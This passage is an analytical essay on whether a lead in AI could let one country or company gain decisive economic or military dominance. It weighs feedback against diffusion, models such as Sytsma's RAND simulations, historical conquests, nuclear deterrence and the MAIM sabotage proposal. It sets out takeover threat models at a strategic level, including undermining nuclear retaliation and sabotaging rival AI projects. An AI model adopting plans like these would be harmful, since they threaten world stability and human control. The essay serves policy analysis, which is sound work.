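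Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. By his figures, Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't itself grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73 per cent.) The comparison supports his view only up to a point, since Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half. The United States and its allies, however, already produce more than half of world output together.

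The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of total output would still have more than half. It could also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

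That reply assumes both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output and the others produce 40. If the leader's output falls to a third of its former level and the others' falls only to a half, each side produces 20 per cent of the original world total, and the leader has lost its advantage. A country that specialises heavily in AI could well depend more on foreign factories than they depend on it.

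Davidson is least sure about copying. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies that already existed. He expects the same forces to operate after AI can do human work. American AI systems would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An AI company would therefore sell its services to, for example, a German manufacturer, and its system would tell the German workers how to build better robots. Competing AI companies would be eager to make such deals. The new factories would be in Germany, and so would the next generation of factories that they built.

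A government could forbid these sales, but it would give up income to keep others poor. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries might. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made such an effort, and he doesn't know whether it would.

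The last objection is that members of a bloc might fear being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to join the 51. Davidson finds this objection less convincing for a bloc with a strong common ideology, and it does not apply to a single country whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away.

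Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would need more than half of the world's buildings and machines, which are worth about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion and doubling every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he had estimated elsewhere that physical capital would double about once a year after the arrival of human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He first said he would bet against monthly doubling so early, but later added that the right starting point was the more capable AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, which makes fast doubling more plausible.

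### Feedback against diffusion

Kokotajlo's and Davidson's arguments both turn on whether the leader's gains help it make further gains faster than its rivals can copy them. In the simplest form,

yearly change in the gap = (feedback − diffusion) × gap.

If feedback widens the gap by 10 per cent a year and diffusion closes it by 15 per cent, the gap halves in about 14 years. If feedback widens it by 20 per cent instead, the gap doubles in about 14 years. A moderate change in either force can therefore make a shrinking lead grow.

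*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, develops this idea into a model of two competing economies. Sytsma defines a country as having a decisive economic advantage when such feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could then dominate the follower politically or by force.

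The model tracks gaps in the quality of the two sides' AI, in how widely each has deployed it, and in the hardware available to run it. In some versions it also tracks a gap in other capital, such as buildings. Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two sides are equal. The gaps affect one another in several ways:

- Wider deployment produces experience that improves the technology, with strength *β*.
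- Better technology encourages wider deployment, with strength *ρ*.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, with strength *μ*.
- A shortage of hardware holds back deployment.

Each gap also has its own tendency to grow or shrink, which Sytsma calls *λ*. A negative *λ* means that the gap would close by itself, for example because rivals copy the technology. If *λ* is positive for the technology gap, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion, and the lead always grows.

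A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. If there is plenty of hardware, this happens when

*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z,

where *λ*ₓ belongs to the technology gap and *λ*_z to the deployment gap. Suppose each gap would close by 20 per cent a year on its own, so that both values are −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year. So in this model a leader can keep pulling away even though its rival never stops copying, which would satisfy premise 3 without secrecy.

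When hardware is scarce, growth depends more on reinvestment. The leader spends its higher income on chips and data centres. These allow wider deployment, which improves its technology and raises its income again.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true strength of these effects, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a temporary advantage of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the results for the 3-month and 24-month advantages.

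| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The length of the head start hardly affected whether a lead grew, but longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. In the middle group of runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

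About half of all runs (2,024) reached a hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of these, the technology gap was self-reinforcing. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. Only 2 depended on the loop between deployment and learning alone, because a leader that expands its use of AI quickly tends to run short of hardware. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer.

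These shares reflect the chosen ranges more than they reflect the world. Sytsma drew *λ*ₓ uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, and five-eighths of that range is above zero, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a growing lead built in from the start. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, about half still diverged, but only 82, or about one in 18, reached a hundredfold gap. For anyone who doubts that technology will feed on itself in this way, that last figure is more relevant than the share that diverged.

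The upper limit of 0.5 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months. Suppose automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader, half of the improvement matters to the wider economy, and a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying. The leader then gains

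0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

a year. But this is a fixed gain each year, whereas the model multiplies *λ*ₓ by the size of the gap. A leader with a gap of 2 would gain 1 a year instead of 0.5, and a larger gap would grow faster still. The assumption that a quarter of the advantage survives copying is also much of what premise 3 has to establish.

### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new capacity. In its medium version, it cuts learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware by a fifth, worsens the effects of hardware shortages, and helps close the technology gap. The other response, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical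 standards and rules on government purchases.

| Response | Avoided a hundredfold gap, with self-reinforcing technology | Avoided it, without self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium | 1% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When the technology was self-reinforcing, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average in the runs that still reached it. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial then succeeded in about a quarter of these cases. The follower had much better chances when the technology was not self-reinforcing, although these success rates come from only about 80 runs.

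It isn't clear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions. The follower or its allies would need to control something the leader cannot replace. In practice, the United States, which has the stronger AI industry, has restricted chip exports to China.

### Gaps that keep growing

Sytsma's results depend heavily on measuring gaps as logarithms and letting them grow exponentially. Each time the logarithm of a ratio doubles, the ratio is squared, so a threefold advantage becomes ninefold and then 81-fold. The leader grows faster than the follower, and the difference between their growth rates keeps increasing. Davidson's equation has a similar effect.

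Historical evidence better supports the opposite pattern, in which countries that are further behind can grow faster because they have more to copy, as Japan and China did. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large gap instead of growing without limit. The model also has no trade in goods between the two economies, so it leaves out Davidson's German factories. It doesn't allow for governments and alliances that change course as they see a rival pulling away.

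It also assumes that AI can replace people in every job. If people are still needed for some of the work, extra AI adds less to output. Sytsma finds that a lead could still grow in that case, but probably on a different timescale.

So far, diffusion in AI seems to be keeping pace with feedback, since the British government's cybersecurity tests show no sign of a widening gap and the three leading American companies are nearly level. A lag can hold steady even when there is feedback. For example, if new spending widens the gap by 0.1 a year on the logarithmic scale and copying closes it by 20 per cent a year, the gap settles at 0.5. It would start to grow only if AI sped up the leaders' own research enough to outweigh the copying.

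Public tests might be slow to show a growing lead, because a company whose AI had begun to accelerate its research would have good reason to keep its best models to itself. Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in the transition. Their rivals might notice the silence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942 when he saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

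## Whether a technological lead brings decisive power

Even a large and growing lead satisfies premise 4 only if the leader can use it to control everyone else. To do so, the leader must defeat or outlast every rival that resists, prevent retaliation severe enough to make victory worthless, and stop the losers from catching up later.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in other ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could ignore even those weapons. As long as several states have nuclear weapons, only a strategic monopoly would count as a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

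A nuclear-armed country can deter an attack as long as its leaders are able and willing to order a counterattack, enough of its weapons survive, and the attacker cares about the damage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that anyone seeking dominance has to remove at least one of these conditions, for example by destroying the weapons or building defences that stop them.

### A lead of 30 years

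Kokotajlo's argument about hoarding assumes that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have taken over the whole world of 30 years earlier. Using the chess rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 per cent of games, he guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He adds that he is no historian.

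His naval example is that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 so obsolete by 1860 that a single new ship could defeat all the old ones together. The American Civil War soon tested this. In March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships in an afternoon while their shot bounced off its armour. A third ran aground in water too shallow for the *Virginia* to follow, and a Union ironclad arrived that night. Two months later the Confederates abandoned the *Virginia*'s home port, and the crew blew up the ship. At the Battle of Lissa in 1866, an Austrian wooden battleship rammed an Italian ironclad, took heavy fire and still reached harbour.

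Those ships were only a few years apart, so a 30-year gap is a fairer test of the claim. HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906 could have beaten any warship of 1876, but it carried only about 800 shells for its main guns. Roughly 3 per cent of heavy shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and at that rate 800 shells would score about 24 hits. More would have hit at close range, but one ship could hardly have sunk every fleet in the world before it ran out of shells and coal. A squadron of such ships with access to friendly ports probably could have.

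Kokotajlo says that aircraft fighting against aircraft 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. That is probably right about air combat, but winning in the air does not by itself conquer a country. In the Second World War, the Allies dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, but it surrendered only after their armies had overrun it.

Numbers can also make up for quality. In a simple model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War,

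fighting strength = quality × number².

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, which summarises a 2026 study by RAND, compares Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, with the American P-51. The Me 262 was roughly nine times as lethal, so the Americans needed three times as many aircraft to match it. Germany in 1939 had about a twentieth as many people as the world of 1910. If it had fought everyone at once, with forces in proportion to population, it would have needed weapons about 400 times as good. But enemies can rarely bring all their forces to one place, which helps to explain how small, advanced countries have beaten large empires.

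Countries with better technology have lost to less advanced opponents. Ethiopia, for example, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 with a much larger army and modern rifles bought from Europeans, including Italians. This counts against Kokotajlo's view that any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had stayed out.

The claim is therefore plausible for defeating any single country of 30 years earlier, but much less certain for conquering and holding all of them. Nuclear weapons make conquest even harder. The United States in 2026 has only about 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, while Russia in 1996 had several thousand long-range warheads. Thirty years of ordinary progress would not have let the United States disarm the Russia of 1996 safely.

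### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The Aztecs lacked the Spaniards' steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, so the technological gap was far wider than 30 years. Historians disagree about how much of the Spanish victory this gap explains.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought him and then joined him. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took its ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner. The Spaniards had better technology, but in June 1520 the inhabitants drove them out and killed more than half of them.

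The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox, which had arrived with another Spanish expedition, then swept through central Mexico and killed Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés besieged the capital in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, perhaps as many as 200,000. The city fell after nearly three months.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victory mainly to disease and divisions among the local peoples, and then to steel weapons, especially swords. The anthropologist Ross Hassig stresses that the Tlaxcalans and Spain's other allies were pursuing their own aims and did most of the fighting, and he notes that smallpox struck them as well as the Aztecs. Camilla Townsend gives technology a larger role. In her view, the Aztecs soon recognised how much better the Spaniards' equipment was, and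 ships could always bring more men, horses and steel.

The effect of technology is clearer in Peru. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca. The Spaniards killed thousands of his largely unarmed attendants and lost nobody. In 1536 about 190 Spaniards, with some local allies, held the city of Cuzco for months against an Inca army many times larger. The military historian John Guilmartin attributes such results mainly to steel weapons and horses.

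But Pizarro had arrived at the end of a civil war. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar, whose supporters at first welcomed the Spaniards. The Huanca, whom the Incas had conquered, supplied Pizarro with porters, food and soldiers, and later gave the Spanish courts detailed accounts of what they had provided. Even with such help, the Spaniards did not take the last Inca stronghold until 1572.

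The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, destroyed seven Spanish towns after 1598, and kept most of their land until the 1880s. They had no emperor or capital for the Spaniards to capture. The Spaniards evidently did best against centralised empires with many resentful subjects.

For premise 4, these conquests suggest that a small group with better technology may not have to outmatch everyone, because it can exploit quarrels between much larger groups. The Tlaxcalans probably thought they were using the Spaniards. But this also makes the conquests a weaker analogy for a machine or laboratory that overwhelms a united world by technology alone. Neither empire could retaliate against Spain, whereas a modern nuclear power could strike the attacker's homeland.

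### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. No other country has had such a clear lead in such an important weapon, yet the United States did not use it to make the Soviet Union submit.

For most of that time it had few bombs. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives these figures:

| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile |
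|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1946 | 11 |
| 1947 | 32 |
| 1948 | 110 |
| 1949 | 235 |

Another count gives a stockpile of 13 bombs at the end of June 1947, so the annual figures probably describe the end of each year. These figures overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and assembling one took 39 people more than two days. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466.

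The size of the US nuclear stockpile was so secret that few people could have planned around it. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government did not release the figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

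Planners also knew too little about their targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes Pincher, a plan for an atomic air offensive combined with a blockade. The plan contained no detailed analysis of targets because the intelligence was too poor. Another plan, from late 1949, listed 123 targets, but the air force had enough information to attack only 60 of them. It would have had to send reconnaissance aircraft over the rest after the war began.

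In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated what an attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The *Harmon Report* (1949) predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties among the cities' 28 million inhabitants. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, though not permanently. The bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, nor would it stop Soviet armies from advancing quickly into western Europe. The committee still considered early use of the atomic bomb essential if war came.

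The report's doubts about surrender were reasonable. The Soviet Union had recently lost about 27 million people in its war with Germany, ten times the report's highest estimate of deaths, and had still fought on to Berlin. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it could not have occupied the Soviet Union.

The atomic monopoly did not give American diplomats control over smaller disputes either. The Soviet government blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had dozens of bombs. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but they had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

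Truman was also unwilling to start such a war. He told officials in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. Several senior officers and some civilians argued for attacking before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, but the idea never became policy. American officials also expected the monopoly to last well beyond 1949, so they felt less pressure to use it while they could.

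A ruthless government might have acted differently, but the United States had more than 100 bombs only in the last year or so of its monopoly, when the Soviet bomb was nearly ready. Anyone planning to use a short lead faces the same difficulty, because they have to produce a new weapon in quantity before their rivals produce their own.

### Afghanistan

The United States overthrew Afghanistan's Taliban government in about two months in late 2001. American aircraft did much of the damage, and Afghan militias did most of the fighting on the ground, rather as the Tlaxcalans had for Cortés. The Taliban retook Kabul twenty years later, as the last American forces were leaving a war that had cost about $2.3 trillion.

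The American economy was more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's, and American weapons were better in almost every category. But Taliban fighters could hide among villagers, cross into Pakistan and wait. The United States wanted a stable, friendly government, and better weapons did little to make Afghans support one.

The war was also limited. The United States could have killed far more people, but it had no aim that would have justified doing so. An actor fighting for world domination might accept far more death and destruction. It might also need fewer soldiers to hold territory. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that AI-controlled robots could one day police an entire population for a dictator. If he is right, the Taliban's victory is weaker evidence about the future. But robots would have to tell fighters from farmers in every village, and a government would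 need to build and maintain them in enormous numbers.

### Horowitz's theory of who gains

Britain completed the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies gained most from the idea. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw carriers as a source of aircraft to spot for the battleships' guns. The Americans and Japanese turned carriers into floating airfields that could attack a fleet from far beyond gun range.

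Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses this case to illustrate what he calls adoption capacity theory. How quickly a military innovation spreads, and who benefits, depends on two requirements:

- **Money.** An innovation is harder to adopt if each unit is expensive and if the technology has only military uses, so that no commercial market helps to pay for it.
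- **Organisational change.** An innovation is harder to adopt if it changes what an armed force considers its main task, or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so they mostly favour states that can pay. Carrier warfare requires a great deal of money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered it. Suicide bombing costs little but was hard for established groups to accept, and Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it more readily. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, object to his use of a group's age to measure its flexibility. They think size would be a better measure, and using it could change the theory's predictions about who adopts first.

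The theory implies that an inventor can lose its advantage without anyone stealing the design. A leading armed force is especially at risk, because officers who already consider themselves the best see little reason to change. A weapon's effect also depends on who else has it. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, it contributed to the trench stalemate of the First World War.

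### How quickly armed forces absorb AI

If armies need years to make use of AI, a technological lead of a few months may bring no military advantage. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argued this in 2026 about the gap between American and Chinese models. Aaron Estes, a former defence official whom it interviewed, said that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that troops trust. They need clean data, clear lines of authority, and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. Many also depend on an internet connection that an enemy would try to cut.

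These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody has measured the delay well. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately judge how far China's armed forces have integrated AI. In the United States, CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says that the military staff system, which follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow for AI and that smaller teams need to replace it.

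Some uses have spread faster. The Pentagon began Project Maven, its first large effort to analyse drone video with AI, in 2017, and the software was in use within months. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Armed forces can evidently add AI to an existing task much faster than they can reorganise themselves around it.

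An AI system that could redesign and run an organisation might shorten this delay. But officers would have to let it do so, and a force that handed over command before testing the system in combat would take an enormous risk.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with perhaps a 20- to 30-year technological lead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

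Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might then give as great a military advantage as the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of months might give the same advantage.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, even as an example of conventional war. Coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as failing to prepare their positions properly. American marines with older tanks also suffered few losses. The coalition had a limited aim, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

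More importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, send tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined nuclear retaliation, but treats this as a condition that the case for racing has to meet.

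### Submarines and retaliation

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. They patrol millions of square kilometres of ocean, and seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before it can fire. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90,

so there is still about one chance in ten that at least one survives. If that submarine carried 80 warheads and missile defences stopped each with 99 per cent probability, the chance that at least one got through would be

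1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55.

Aschenbrenner supports his hopes for missile defence by noting that Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 Iranian missiles in 2024. That is an excellent result against conventional weapons, but a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through, and each could destroy a city.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. If *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself, the prize has to be worth at least

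*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 1,000 if the defender retaliates. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 112 units. With a 99 per cent chance, that threshold falls to about 11. A defender can therefore deter an attack without being sure that its weapons would survive, but deterrence weakens as the attacker's odds improve.

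*Strategic Preemption* then argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, has no equivalent of retaliation, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. This assumes premise 4 without testing it. The loser would still have submarines at sea when the winner finished its AI, and might be able to retaliate with them.

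The survival calculation also has a weakness, because it treats each submarine's fate as independent when a new way of seeing through the ocean could expose all of them at once. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that replacing submarines takes a long time. Construction of the first American *Columbia*-class boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI made military research ten times faster, an attacker could make 110 years of ordinary progress in those 11 years.

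Defenders have quicker options, such as keeping more submarines at sea, using decoys, or spreading their weapons across more kinds of launcher. They may also have advanced AI to help with hiding. Against a rival months behind, superintelligence would have to overcome these responses as well as the submarines' present design. This is possible, but Aschenbrenner names the kinds of technology he expects without estimating how long any would take to build and deploy.

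A lead can also be dangerous without being decisive. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could help a country find an enemy's warheads or attack its command systems. A government that feared losing its weapons this way might use them early in a crisis, even if the leading country had no plan to attack.

### RAND's uncertainty

Researchers at RAND treat a sudden military advantage as a serious possibility but do not predict one. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to the US Senate, Mitre (2025) said that AGI "might" produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind. He cited Horowitz's view that adopting a technology generally matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. The victim of even a perfect cyberattack of this sort could still retaliate with nuclear weapons,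 unless the attack also disabled the systems that control them.

One possibility raised in the papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is that the danger would be greatest in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments could misjudge how close a rival is.

Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, breaks the question into smaller contests, such as quantity against quality and hiding against finding. The study uses Lanchester's model to show how cheap drones might beat better aircraft. In ScienceBlog's account, 950 simple drones face 300 advanced jets that are each nine times as effective. Their fighting strengths are

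950² = 902,500 and 9 × 300² = 810,000,

so the drones win. A robotic fighter might cost less than a quarter as much as a Chinese J-20. An actor with the best technology could therefore lose to one with better factories.

According to the study, AI is likely to help forces hide by adding to the enemy's confusion. Systems it calls "fog of war machines" would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and real movements so that an enemy could not tell which were real. The study also argues that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of mathematical problems that no known method always solves quickly. This is a weak reason to think that forces can stay hidden, because computers often find good approximate answers to such problems. The study's stronger point is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information that its sensors never collected.

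Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner could reply that RAND describes better versions of present weapons, whereas superintelligence might invent weapons that make those contests irrelevant. The Me 262's nine-to-one advantage may be about the largest that one advanced country has achieved over another, but such countries have never been a century apart in technology. RAND's figures are therefore a better guide to a lead of months at the current pace than to a lead after an intelligence explosion.

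### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could bring a strategic monopoly, but they expect that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It would start with espionage and covert interference and, if necessary, move to open cyberattacks or the bombing of data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

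Rivals would have a second reason to act, because a project that lost control of its AI could endanger everyone. Protecting a project would also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

However, MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A government retaliating against a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on its own judgement of where another country's research is heading. AI has improved through many small steps, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A project could also look much like ordinary commercial computing until late, and an intelligence explosion lasting weeks would leave little time to notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and agreed warnings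 to reduce these dangers, but rivals would have to accept these measures while competing.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment that became public in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. A company with copies of its model in several places could resume work after losing a data centre. And if the project belonged to a nuclear power, bombing it would risk the retaliation that is supposed to restrain the leader.

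Governments have often been more cautious than MAIM requires. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state is known to have made a comparable peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a rival as strong as itself.
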